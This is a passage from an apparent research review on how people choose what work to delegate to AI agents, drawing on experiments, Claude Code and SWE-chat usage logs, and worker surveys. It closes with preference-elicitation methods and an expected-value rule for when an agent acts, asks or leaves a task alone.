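Dietvorst and colleagues found that letting people change the output improved results, while Zhu and colleagues found that it wasted much of the benefit. The two findings are compatible. Dietvorst's participants could mostly make only limited changes, and many would otherwise have rejected the model altogether. Those who could change the model's predictions without limit changed them by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 4.7 among those who chose the model with a limit of 10. The chip traders in Zhu's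 study had no limit, and those willing to use the Delegate could do so. Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent acts by itself after giving its user a short time to veto, much like the sixth of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels.

The chip game can't show why people liked the Advisor. They may have wanted to make the final decision, or underestimated the AI. The game is also stylised, and newer models have overtaken the one it used.

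Other experiments find much less reluctance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), 23 expert players teamed up with 16 AI agents in a question-answering competition and decided when to hand a question over. The mixed teams beat both people alone and AI alone. The experts passed up correct AI suggestions at 3.7% of opportunities and followed misleading ones at 1.5%. Both rates are far lower than the 47% in the experiment with shapes, though the measures aren't strictly comparable. Players who know their subject and want to win may have a better idea of when they need help.

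When a player and an agent disagreed, the agent's reported confidence was barely better than chance at indicating whether the agent was right. The rule that worked so well for the image classifier in 2018 depends on an AI whose confidence reliably drops when it is likely to be wrong, so a developer can't assume the rule will work for an agent built on a language model.

An AI's aim also affects whether people delegate to it. TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a summary from a Swiss economics institute, describes an experiment on choosing between lotteries. From the start, most participants were willing to delegate to an algorithm that maximised their expected winnings. Clearly fewer would delegate to one designed to choose as they would have, based on their past choices, and those who did were more likely to drop it after a round that paid nothing. The researchers ruled out dissatisfaction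 with the algorithms' choices as the main reason for the difference. People may find it easier to delegate to a machine with a simple aim than to one meant to predict what they would choose, which would be a problem for an agent that learns from its user's past choices.

Experience also changes whether people delegate. *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm*, from the German research centre RC Trust, reports on games in which players could have an AI play for them. Players were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more than playing themselves, and less likely if it had earned them less. This means they did not keep their turns purely because they valued control, since a good result from the AI would then have made no difference.

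### Three reasons for keeping a task

The accountant who turned down up to £1.50 a pair may value control, overrate herself, or underrate the agent. The experimenter can divide the sum among these three causes by asking what she believes. Suppose she thinks she is right 80% of the time and the agent 87%, when the true figures are 70% and 90%. At the 50p fee where she switches, she expects £8.00 from her own answers and £8.20 from the agent's.

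| Reason | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| She overrates herself | £8.00 − £7.00 | £1.00 |
| She underrates the agent | £8.50 − £8.20 | £0.30 |
| She values control | £8.20 − £8.00 | £0.20 |

Of the £1.50, only 20p is a price she would knowingly pay. With different beliefs, all of it could be.

To make this calculation, an experimenter needs to ask participants how well they expect each party to do on the specific item, and to ask before they choose so that they don't adjust their answers to justify the choice. The quiz experiment did this. The working paper estimates that participants bet on themselves about ten percentage points more often than people with accurate beliefs would have, with roughly two thirds of the excess due to overconfidence and one third to valuing control. But the other party was a person, whom participants knew little about.

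To see whether that mattered, Owens and colleagues gave one group their partner's score on an earlier quiz, the partner's own estimate, and the share of previous participants who had got the question right. Across all choices, the gap between what people believed and what they chose almost disappeared, but the average premium per person was no smaller. A few participants who repeatedly bet against themselves account for much of the difference. The group had only 26 people, so it is hard to conclude more.

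The experiment with shapes used algorithms, but the researchers told participants how accurate each one was and didn't check whether they believed it. Fügener and colleagues measured how certain people were about each photograph but gave them only the AI's overall accuracy. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) sets out a way to measure people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy. Participants report how accurate they think the AI is before each trial, in tasks that involve grammar, travel and questions about images, and the study tests whether those beliefs predict when participants delegate. Combining this method with the quiz experiment's questions about a participant's own chances would separate all three reasons when the delegate is an AI agent.

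The reasons matter because they call for different responses. If the accountant keeps the matching because she wrongly thinks she is more accurate, leaving it with her works against her own aim of accurate books. The remedy is to show her how often she and the agent have each been right on similar entries. If she underrates the agent, she needs to see its record on her own client's ledger, including its mistakes. In both cases, better information should change her choice, and she should be glad of the change.

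If she knows all this and still wants to do the matching, there is nothing to correct. Owens and colleagues make a similar point about welfare. Losing money because of a mistaken belief is easy to count as harm, but it isn't clear that giving up money for control should be. She is accepting a loss to get something she values, as she would if she paid more for an office with a window. She would still make this part of her choice after reflection and with correct beliefs, so it belongs to her reflective allocation, and an agent should respect it without asking her to justify it.

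One objection is that the taste for control may itself rest on a mistake. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues speculate that people came to enjoy choosing because their own choices usually suit them better than choices made by others, and because acting for oneself teaches what works. A taste with those origins could lead people to keep control even when the other party would reliably choose better. But many tastes have such origins, and learning where a taste came from doesn't usually make it go away. The accountant may also have good reasons that the experiment left out, such as answering to her client for the result. An agent should take both her pleasure in deciding and her sense of responsibility seriously, though a premium measured in a laboratory doesn't separate the two.

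The better objection is that her preference may also harm other people. When players in the chip game used the Delegate, opponents without its help earned 21.6% more, because the AI's proposals gave everyone better trades to choose from. A player who insisted on bargaining alone therefore cost the others money too. If the accountant's matching is less accurate than the agent's, her client suffers from some of the errors and her firm pays for the hours. Her preference still counts, but the client and the firm are entitled to a say in how much of this burden they accept.

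Who corrects people's beliefs also matters, because a company that sells an agent earns more when people delegate more, and so has a reason to treat every refusal as a misunderstanding. The experiments suggest a fairer test, which is to show the accountant her own record and the agent's on work that someone else has checked. If she still chooses to do the matching herself, the company should stop trying to persuade her.

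## Usage records of what people hand to AI agents

Companies that run AI agents log every instruction a user gives and every action the agent takes. These logs are the most direct evidence outside the laboratory of how people actually divide work with an agent, and they cover people's own work rather than the tasks researchers design for paid experiments. Most of what companies have published concerns programmers, who were the first to use agents in large numbers.

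### Who plans and who executes

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session the user wrote about four prompts, and for each prompt the agent took an average of around ten actions, such as reading a file, editing code or running a command.

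To find out who decided what, the researchers had an AI model read the transcript of each session and do three things:

1. List every meaningful decision in the session.
2. Label each one as planning or execution. Planning covers what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution covers which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.
3. Credit each decision to the user or to Claude.

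On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. With a similar split, if the accountant asked for a program to match her bank entries, she would decide most of what the program must do and when it is good enough, and the agent would decide most of how to write it.

Claude took about eight actions per prompt even in sessions where users made more than 80% of the execution decisions. It took about 16 per prompt in sessions where it made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

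The percentages give every decision equal weight, so choosing a file name could count as much as choosing an accounting rule. They also depend on what the transcript contains. If the agent's program treated a two-pound difference as a match and nobody mentioned it, the model reading the transcript could easily miss the decision. The percentages also don't show whether a user wanted Claude to make a planning decision or forgot to specify what they wanted.

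Anthropic checked some of the model's labels against automatic records. Of the sessions the model had labelled as creating or modifying code, more than 90% showed code changes. This suggests the model can recognise the type of work, but it doesn't test whether the model correctly judged who made each decision, which is much harder.

### What experts hand over

The same model rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more than it corrected them. The rating applies to the task at hand, so a senior engineer can be a beginner in an unfamiliar programming language. In one of Anthropic's examples, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert because she can tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a program must enforce and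 notices the unusual case it gets wrong at month-end.

Each prompt set off about five actions and 600 words of output in a typical novice session, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session. People who know the work well evidently still hand over a lot of it.

Much of this gap seems to come from differences in the work itself, however. When the researchers adjusted for the type of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the family of AI model, each step up the scale went with 9% more actions and 13% more output. There are four steps from novice to expert, so the adjusted differences are roughly:

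actions: 1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41

output: 1.13⁴ ≈ 1.63

On comparable tasks, then, an expert's prompt set off about 41% more actions than a novice's, compared with 140% more in the unadjusted figures.

Even the adjusted figures measure how much work the agent does, so they don't show whether experts also hand over more of the decisions. An accountant who puts ten matching rules into one prompt may get a long stretch of work from the agent while leaving it very little to decide. The expertise rating is also partly circular, because precise directions both make someone look like an expert and give the agent enough information to keep going.

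Novices may give the agent less independence because their sessions go wrong more often, not because they want more control. Their sessions ended in success, with hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without having produced any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

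### Approving less and interrupting more

People also change how closely they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. At the time, the agent asked permission before each action unless the user had told it not to.

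Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions of experience interrupted it in about 5% of turns, and those with much more experience did so in about 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.

People can auto-approve more and also interrupt more without trusting the agent less, because someone who approves each action individually has little need to interrupt. If the agent proposes to write off an old ledger item, the accountant can refuse before anything happens. Once she lets it work through the ledger without asking, she can only stop it halfway by interrupting. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

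The switch to auto-approval could in principle explain the whole increase in interruptions, but only under rather extreme assumptions. Suppose experience has no effect except to make people auto-approve more sessions, and that all sessions have the same number of turns. Users would then have to interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't:

new users: (0.8 × 1%) + (0.2 × 21%) = 5%

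experienced users: (0.6 × 1%) + (0.4 × 21%) = 9%

A twenty-one-fold difference seems too large, so there is probably another cause. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have a better sense of when to step in and may bring harder tasks that need more of their input.

The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. More cautious people may have stopped using the agent or used it only occasionally. Some of the increase in auto-approval could therefore come from fewer cautious people reaching high session counts, even if few individuals changed their habits.

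Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than taking back control. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent cause. In 32%, users were correcting the agent or supplying technical context it lacked, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 7% came from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the code or releasing it. These are the clearest cases of people reserving part of the work for themselves, and an agent that assumed this of every interruption would usually be wrong.

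The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth. If only the agent's abilities mattered, one would expect a jump at each new model release. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. That may well be right, but Anthropic sells the agent and so has an interest in this conclusion.

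### Sessions that outsiders can examine

Few outsiders can check a company's analysis of its logs, but some programmers make their own logs public. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects nearly 18,000 sessions from more than 700 open-source projects whose developers had installed a tool that records their work with coding agents. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. The tool also tracks who wrote each line of code that ends up in the project.

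| Who wrote the code that the project kept | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| The agent, more than 99% of it | 41% |
| Both | 34% |
| The person, all of it | 25% |

On average the agent wrote 55% of the code, but in two thirds of sessions either the agent or the person wrote nearly all of it. In laboratory studies, by contrast, operators mostly chose intermediate levels of automation. When people wrote all the code themselves, they used the agent for other jobs, such as explaining existing code or finding the cause of an error.

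Users kept directing the agent even when it wrote all of the code. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and the rate was much the same whether the agent had written all of the code or none. A developer who used only lines of code to decide how much work the agent should do would see total delegation in sessions where users still objected to nearly half of the results.

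The timing of interruptions also fits the split between planning and execution. Claude Code has a mode in which it works out a plan before changing anything. Leaving that mode to start carrying out the plan made up 0.1% of all the actions Baumann and colleagues recorded, but 14.7% of the last actions before a user interrupted. The product encourages interruptions at that point by presenting the plan for approval, so the pattern reflects its design as well as users' wishes.

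The company's study and the public sessions disagree on whether Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic found that it does, especially on complex tasks. In the public sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. The studies covered different groups of users and may have counted these events differently, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on either ranking.

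The developers in the public sessions had also chosen to try a new tool and publish their work, and about 16% of the sessions came from the toolmaker's own project. More seriously, a session usually didn't enter the collection if the developer threw away all of the agent's work, so the cases most likely to be missing are those in which people took back a whole task.

The division of work is also changing quickly. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in the latest months of data, so a log from last winter is already a poor guide to what programmers hand over now.

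### Beyond programming

What programmers hand to agents may be a poor guide to what other people would. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its public interface for developers, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Code is unusually easy to check, because a programmer can run it and see whether it works. In finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. An accountant can run a matching program in seconds, but that won't show her whether the matches are right.

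Surveys of behaviour can include people who don't appear in the logs, such as those who never use AI. But they rely on respondents to report what they do, so they are weaker evidence of any particular action than a log is.

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used four rounds of a national American survey, covering nearly 14,000 workers between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation, according to the government catalogue that WORKBank also used. Workers picked the tasks they did, and then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI, which includes chatbots as well as agents.

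In May 2026, 45% of workers used AI for their jobs. Bick and colleagues call this adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, over a fifth of workers used AI. But the share of people doing a task who used AI for it was above half for fewer than 3% of tasks, and above 70% for none.

Similarly, LeadDev's *What 15 million Gemini conversations tell us about AI at work* (2026) reports from Google's logs that even in occupations that have adopted AI, the median share of tasks in which it is used is 21%.

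Some of the largest gaps between what AI could do and what people use it for are in work like the accountant's. Only 7.9% of workers who check documents for accuracy or compliance used AI to do it. Bick and colleagues would have predicted 27.6% from estimates of what the technology can do. They suggest that regulation, privacy and liability keep people from using AI for such tasks. If so, the low figure is weak evidence of whether those workers enjoy checking documents or would like to stop doing it.

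As in the surveys of what workers want, AI use depends far more on the person than on the task. Some people use AI for nearly everything they can, and others use it for almost nothing. The task explained about 11% of the variation in whether someone used AI for it, and adding who the person was raised this to 44%. Age, sex, race and education explained hardly any of the variation.

Habit and practice may account for part of this difference. Bick and colleagues found that workers were more likely to use AI for a given task if their other tasks were ones for which AI is popular. They estimate that a 10-point rise in a worker's use of AI for other tasks raises the chance of using it for a given task by 5 to 7 points. This estimate assumes that people keen on AI don't end up with different tasks from others in the same broad occupation, which may not be true. But if the estimate is roughly right,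 many people who do a task unaided have never learned how to hand it over, and their behaviour is weak evidence that they want to keep it.

None of these figures measures how much of a task the AI did. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve one sentence of a report counts as using AI for the report, just like someone who has an agent write it all. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) comes closer to measuring how people divide work with AI. In July 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed Americans about ten common work tasks, including how much of each one AI performed.

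AI usually did only part of a task. It did most or all of the task for 10% of workers designing computer systems or software, and for less than 7% of workers in each of the other nine tasks. A quarter of workers who kept records used AI for that task. Across all tasks, people used 66% of AI's output with minor edits or none, but only 6% with no changes.

When AI did most or all of a task, workers reported saving time in 53% of cases, compared with 37% when it did part. People presumably hand over whole tasks when AI is good at them, and those tasks would save more time however the work was divided, so this difference alone is not a reason to hand over whole tasks.

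The survey's headline finding is about work that people had already delegated. One in five workers said that AI now did most or all of a task that they or their team had previously given to a coworker or contractor. If the accountant used to have a junior colleague match the entries and now has an agent do it, her own share of the month-end work hasn't changed. A developer can't tell from that switch whether she would give up anything she does herself.

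People who report their own AI use may forget some of it, round up, or keep quiet about tools their employer has banned. They may also not notice AI built into other software, so Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound.

### What a log cannot show

Logs avoid those problems but have others, starting with how easily they can mislead about which tasks people delegate. Bick and colleagues point out that the number of conversations about a task depends on three things:

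conversations = people who do the task × share who use AI for it × conversations each

Suppose 100 accountants all reconcile ledgers and write to clients. Twenty use an agent for the reconciliations, which take 12 conversations a month, and 40 use it for letters, which take three:

reconciliations: 100 × 0.2 × 12 = 240

letters: 100 × 0.4 × 3 = 120

The log contains twice as many conversations about reconciliations, although half as many accountants delegate them. It has no record of the 80 accountants who reconcile by hand.

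The distortion is large. Bick and colleagues compared how AI use was spread across 332 kinds of task in their survey and in published chat logs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The correlations between the survey and the logs were only 0.34, 0.11 and 0.10. One reason is that whoever sorts the conversations rarely knows the user's job. More than 15% of the ChatGPT messages went into a category for editing documents, which is an official task for only 2.4% of workers. Most of those users were probably editing as part of another task, as the accountant would be if she asked for help with a letter about a hotel bill.

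It is also impossible to tell from a log alone whether someone's use of an agent reflects their own wishes or their employer's rules. Wharton Human-AI Research's *From Asking to Doing* describes a study of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which found that fewer than 1% of ordinary consumers used agents of this kind, compared with 17% of people inside companies and nearly everyone at OpenAI. Wharton attributes the differences mainly to how far each organisation is set up to support agents. If the accountant's firm bars agents from client ledgers, the log will have the same gap as if she had chosen to do the matching herself. If the firm requires her to use an agent, the log will show steady use even if she would rather not use one.

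Settings cause a similar problem, because a log may record which setting was on but not whether anyone chose it. When Anthropic measured auto-approval, somebody had to turn it on, so the 40% of experienced users' sessions that used it reflect a choice by the user or perhaps an administrator. The other 60% came from both people who wanted to approve each action and people who had never opened the settings. In August, Anthropic began starting new sessions on most plans without individual approvals. Users on those plans who still approve every action have probably chosen to, while the rest may just have kept the default.

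The same behaviour can therefore be good evidence of a preference in July and almost no evidence of one in September. A developer could recover some of the lost evidence by recording who last changed each setting, when they changed it, and what the default was at the time. If the accountant deliberately made a single change, such as turning approvals back on for client letters, that would be better evidence of the division she wants than months of sessions under a setting she has never seen.

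## How an agent can learn the division a person wants

An agent can ask the accountant what she wants instead of relying only on logs. It can have her rate or rank tasks, offer her choices between arrangements, ask her open questions, edit a plan with her, or watch how she works. Each method produces only an estimate, so the agent also needs a rule for when to act on it and when to check with her first.

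### Ratings and rankings

With ratings, the accountant scores each task on a list from 1 to 5 by how much of it she wants the agent to do, and the agent takes on every task above some cut-off. Rating the tasks takes her a minute or two, but she can give every task a 4. The cut-off is also arbitrary, since her 3 may mean the same as a colleague's 4. And if she gives client letters a 4, the agent still doesn't know whether it may send them.

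Questions about one specific action avoid some of these problems. A survey in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes an agent that can add a 15-minute language review to someone's calendar, where the person can later edit or delete it. Respondents choose whether the agent should propose the next session and wait, or add it and then tell them. A developer can turn that answer into a setting. But each kind of action needs its own question, so the accountant would again have sixteen questions to answer.

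Ranking makes her compare tasks with one another, but putting a long list in order is tedious. A best-worst choice is easier. She sees four tasks at a time and picks the one she would most like to hand over and the one she would least like to. If she picks matching and then sign-off, matching ranks first of the four and sign-off last. That settles five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of the queries and the letters unknown. With a longer list, the agent can show her overlapping sets of four and score each task by how often she picked it as best minus how often she picked it as worst.

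Rankings and best-worst choices put tasks in order, but they don't show which ones a person wants to delegate. Someone who wants to delegate everything and someone who wants to delegate nothing could rank the four tasks identically. The agent therefore has to ask at least one more question, such as whether she would hand over the task in the middle.

### Choices between arrangements

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between options that differ in several ways at once, and researchers estimate how much each feature matters to them. The accountant might choose between an agent that saves her three hours but sends letters without showing her and one that saves her one hour and shows her every letter. Health researchers often use this method, and *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews just their experiments on AI.

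In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, respondents chose between medical visits. Including a clinician raised the chance that they would choose a visit by about 18 percentage points. An AI that performed as well as a general practitioner raised it by 19 points, and one that outperformed specialists raised it by 33. These choices show how much AI performance people would give up to have a clinician, and the reverse. Separate ratings of each feature would not show this, because people could demand both a clinician and an excellent AI.

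To get from choices to weights, researchers usually use a logit model. The economist Daniel McFadden recalls in Access Magazine that he devised it as a practical way to apply ideas from psychology and economics about how people with varying tastes choose among separate alternatives. Each option has a value, V, calculated from its measurable features. The econometrics course slides *Week 4* give the probability that someone chooses option i as:

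P(i) = e^V(i) ÷ the sum of e^V over all the options

If the only options are to delegate a task or keep it, and keeping it has a value of zero, this simplifies to:

P(delegate) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−V))

A person has an even chance of delegating a task with V = 0. The probability approaches 1 as V rises and 0 as V falls, but it never reaches either, because people's choices also depend on things the model leaves out.

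Suppose the accountant has made enough choices for the agent to estimate her weights:

V = hours saved − (0.5 × enjoyment) − (0.8 × stakes)

She rates enjoyment and stakes from 0 to 5. By these weights, she would need to save another half hour to give up a task she enjoys one point more, and another 48 minutes to give up one with stakes one point higher. For a large client whose reconciliations take three hours:

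V = 3 − (0.5 × 1) − (0.8 × 1) = 1.7

P(delegate) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.7)) = 0.85

| Task | Hours saved | Enjoyment | Stakes | V | Probability of delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Expense query | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| Client letter | 1 | 4 | 2 | −2.6 | 0.07 |

The model goes wrong if it omits something that matters to her. If she writes to clients herself because she thinks they deserve a personal reply, the agent will attribute this to enjoyment or high stakes and wrongly apply that explanation to other tasks. The formula also assumes that saving enough time can make up for anything. By these weights, she would probably hand over sign-off if it saved her ten hours, but she may refuse however much time it saved. The agent should store a refusal like that as a fixed rule rather than a very large weight.

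Careless answers also make all the weights look smaller. If haste halved every weight, the three probabilities would become 0.70, 0.46 and 0.21. The agent would then infer that she was fairly open to delegating the letters, when she had just rushed through the questions.

### Which question to ask next

The expense query is the natural task to ask about because its probability, 0.43, is the closest to an even chance. The agent can't predict her answer, but it can already guess what she would say about the reconciliation and the letter. Asking the question with the least certain answer is a simple strategy, and a good one if the agent has to deal with an expense query this afternoon.

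However, her answer may tell the agent little else. Suppose the agent thinks her weights are equally likely to be 0.5 for enjoyment and 0.8 for stakes, or the other way round. The expense query scores 1 on both enjoyment and stakes, so V is −0.3 with either set of weights. Her answer therefore won't help the agent tell which set is right.

A better question for that purpose would be about redesigning her spreadsheets, which takes three hours, has low stakes and is her favourite part of the job (3, 5, 1). With the original weights, the probability that she would delegate it is 0.43, and with the weights reversed it is 0.18. If she says yes, the agent can work out how likely the original weights are:

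0.43 ÷ (0.43 + 0.18) = 0.70

If she says no, their probability falls from 0.50 to 0.41. Before she answers, the agent puts the chance of a yes at about 30%, so it is more certain of this answer than of her answer about the expense query. But it learns more from this answer, and it can apply what it learns to tasks it has never asked about. Statisticians have long studied how to choose the most informative questions, and *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) builds on that work. These questions are more useful to an agent in its first week with the accountant than to one that has worked with her for a year.

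### Questions written by a language model

Ratings and choice experiments require someone to decide in advance which features matter. A language model can write its own questions and adapt them to the answers. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tried three kinds. For the accountant, they might look like this:

- **A case to judge:** "A payment of £412 fits an invoice for £410. Should I match them?"
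- **A yes-or-no question:** "May I write off differences of less than £5?"
- **An open question:** "What makes an expense worth querying?"

For each new case, the model rereads the whole conversation and estimates the probability that the person would say yes, without estimating any weights.

Li and colleagues tested this on 388 people, using GPT-4 and five-minute interviews. The interviews covered which articles people would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. Participants then judged new cases, and the researchers measured how much the interview or paragraph had improved GPT-4's predictions of their answers. The interviews did better than the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the measure also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no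 questions did better than the paragraphs in every comparison, although on the bread question the experiment was too small to rule out chance. People generally found being interviewed no more demanding than writing.

Some of the paragraphs described their writers' preferences wrongly. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". The accountant might similarly tell her agent to query everything over £100, and then be annoyed when it queries a £140 train ticket. Asking her about a few concrete cases would have revealed the exception. That fits *Should I State or Should I Show?*, in which choices predicted later decisions only slightly better than written instructions did (74% correct against 71%).

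None of the three topics was about dividing work, and GPT-4 is now an old model. A more lasting problem is that people can only report preferences they already have. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained to fill in a user's profile with up to ten questions. Its simulated user looks up each answer in a finished profile and replies "No Preference" if the answer isn't there. The accountant has no such profile, and she may not know how blunt a query she would tolerate until she reads one signed with her name.

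*Beyond expert users* (2026) measures how much this matters, using simulated shoppers who form their preferences during the conversation. GPT-5.2 found the right product 57.0% of the time when questions alone could bring out every preference, but only 27.7% of the time when some preferences required the agent to do something other than ask. The accountant's agent could draft the same query in two or three ways and let her react before asking whether she wants to write the queries herself.

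### Editing a plan together

An agent can also make the question concrete by showing the person a plan for the job. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the agent lists its steps in plain language. The user edits them directly or by sending a message, then presses a button to accept the plan. This settles what will happen, and the user and agent can also use an interface to settle who will do each step.

Feng, August and colleagues (2024) built such an interface, *Cocoa*, for scientific researchers. The agent proposes a plan inside the researcher's document and assigns each step to itself or to the researcher, who can change the assignments. It pauses when it reaches one of the researcher's steps and can revise the remaining steps based on the results so far. For the accountant, the agent might collect the receipts and list the odd ones, then wait while she decides which to query.

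In a laboratory study, 16 researchers compared Cocoa with a chat window connected to the same agent. Their median rating for ease of steering was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for the chat window, and they found both about equally easy to use. They reassigned 15 of the 86 steps in their plans (17.4%).

Most participants gave the agent every step, including those Cocoa had assigned to them, so they were not necessarily happy with the division of the other 71 steps. Some were curious how the agent would do, and one mentioned not having time to do any steps. When seven of them used Cocoa on their own projects for a week, they kept more of the work, often assigning themselves strategic decisions, experiments, close reading and writing arguments. One participant would have given the agent more steps if the project had been at an earlier stage.

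Seven volunteers are too few for firm conclusions, and they had also become more familiar with the agent by then. Still, the change suggests that an agent shouldn't treat the first plan someone accepts as a lasting preference. Feng and colleagues found that people kept tasks mainly because they thought they could do them better or because they valued doing them themselves, as when they read important papers to develop their taste in research. A plan shows that the accountant kept a step but not why, so the agent might ask her.

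Joint planning also takes time. Cocoa's users spent about a fifth of each session on it. That may be worthwhile for an unusual job with many steps, but the accountant won't want to plan the same reconciliation with the agent every month.

### Inferring the division from behaviour

An agent could avoid taking up a person's time by learning from what she does. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each completed 20 web tasks with an agent they could interrupt. The researchers sorted people into four groups by how often and when they stepped in, how much they did, and whether they handed control back. One group rarely stepped in. Another stepped in late and finished the task themselves, a third alternated with the agent throughout, and the fourth made brief corrections and returned control.

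The team trained models to predict from the screen and the agent's next action whether the user would step in, and reports that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. The gain was large because the untrained models predicted interruptions far too often. The better trained model was right on 85.3% of steps, but people let the agent continue on 85.3% of steps, so a model that never predicted an interruption would have been just as accurate. A better measure combines the share of interruptions a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained model scored 0.30, while a rule that predicted an interruption at every step scored 0.26.

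Huq and colleagues also built the models into a working agent that asked for help only when it predicted that the user would step in. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than an earlier group had rated the original agent, but only four of the 16 had used both agents. The new agent also interrupted people less, so an agent that asked just as rarely but at random moments might have been rated almost as highly.

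Like the programmers who interrupted Claude Code, Huq's participants often stepped in to fix a problem, not to take over work they wanted to do themselves. Some realised only while watching that they cared about something, such as the brand of toothpaste the agent was buying. The researchers had to exclude people who never stepped in from the training data, because there were no interventions to predict. Those people might have been content, or they might not have been paying attention.

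In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) tried to detect when people wanted to change the division. Twenty-one chess players each played a full game with an AI partner of intermediate club strength while a webcam tracked their eyes. On every turn, the player either chose which type of piece to move and let the AI choose the move, or let the AI choose the piece and then made the move. The players switched roles on 405 of 1,167 moves.

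Players' gaze was more spread out over the board before they switched. The objective complexity of the position didn't predict switching, although players often said in interviews that difficulty had influenced them. A program trained on the players' gaze and earlier choices, the position and the clock predicted switches moderately well. It scored 0.56 on a measure of how well it separated switches from other turns, where guessing would score 0.39. About half of the switches it predicted were correct, and it identified 56% of the real ones.

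Gaze played a small part in these predictions, according to Nargund and colleagues' own comparisons, though they conclude that it contributed strongly. The program scored 0.51 when given only the position on the board and 0.42, barely better than guessing, when given only gaze and timing. An agent would probably learn more about when the accountant wanted to take over by looking at the ledger in front of her than by watching her eyes.

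A switch is also hard to interpret because players had different reasons for their choices. Some handed over the choice of piece because they had too many options. Others kept it to stop the AI from blundering. One let the AI choose the piece in an obvious position to test whether it would choose correctly. If the accountant gives the agent one easy reconciliation as a test, the agent shouldn't take this as permission to do the rest. Moves after a switch were about 29% worse by a standard chess measure, though players may have switched when they were already struggling. Nargund and colleagues recommend using such predictions to offer people a different division, without imposing one.

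### When to act, ask or leave the task alone

Each method gives the agent a probability that the accountant wants to delegate a task. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a way to act on such a probability. Horvitz had built LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program that estimated from the text of a message how likely the reader was to want to schedule a meeting. It could open the calendar, ask whether the reader wanted help, or do nothing. Horvitz assigned a value to each possible outcome, and LookOut chose the option with the highest expected value.

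The same approach works for the accountant's agent. Let p be the probability that she wants it to do a task. She gains 10 if it does a task she wanted it to do and loses 40 if it does one she wanted to keep. She loses 1 each time it asks her a question, and leaving the task alone is worth 0. Assume she answers carefully, so after asking, the agent does the task only when she wants it to.

act: 10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40

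ask: 10p − 1

leave alone: 0

Asking is better than leaving the task alone when 10p − 1 is above 0, which means p is above 0.1. Acting is better than asking when 50p − 40 is above 10p − 1, which means p is above 0.975. Between 0.1 and 0.975, the agent should ask.

| Task | p | Act | Ask | Leave alone | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | 0.85 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 | Ask |
| Expense query | 0.43 | −18.5 | 3.3 | 0 | Ask |
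| Client letter | 0.07 | −36.5 | −0.3 | 0 | Leave alone |

An agent that couldn't ask would do the reconciliation, because acting beats doing nothing whenever p is above 0.8. If it can ask, 85% isn't certain enough. In general, the two thresholds are:

ask if p is above: cost of a question ÷ benefit

act if p is above: 1 − (cost of a question ÷ cost of an unwanted action)

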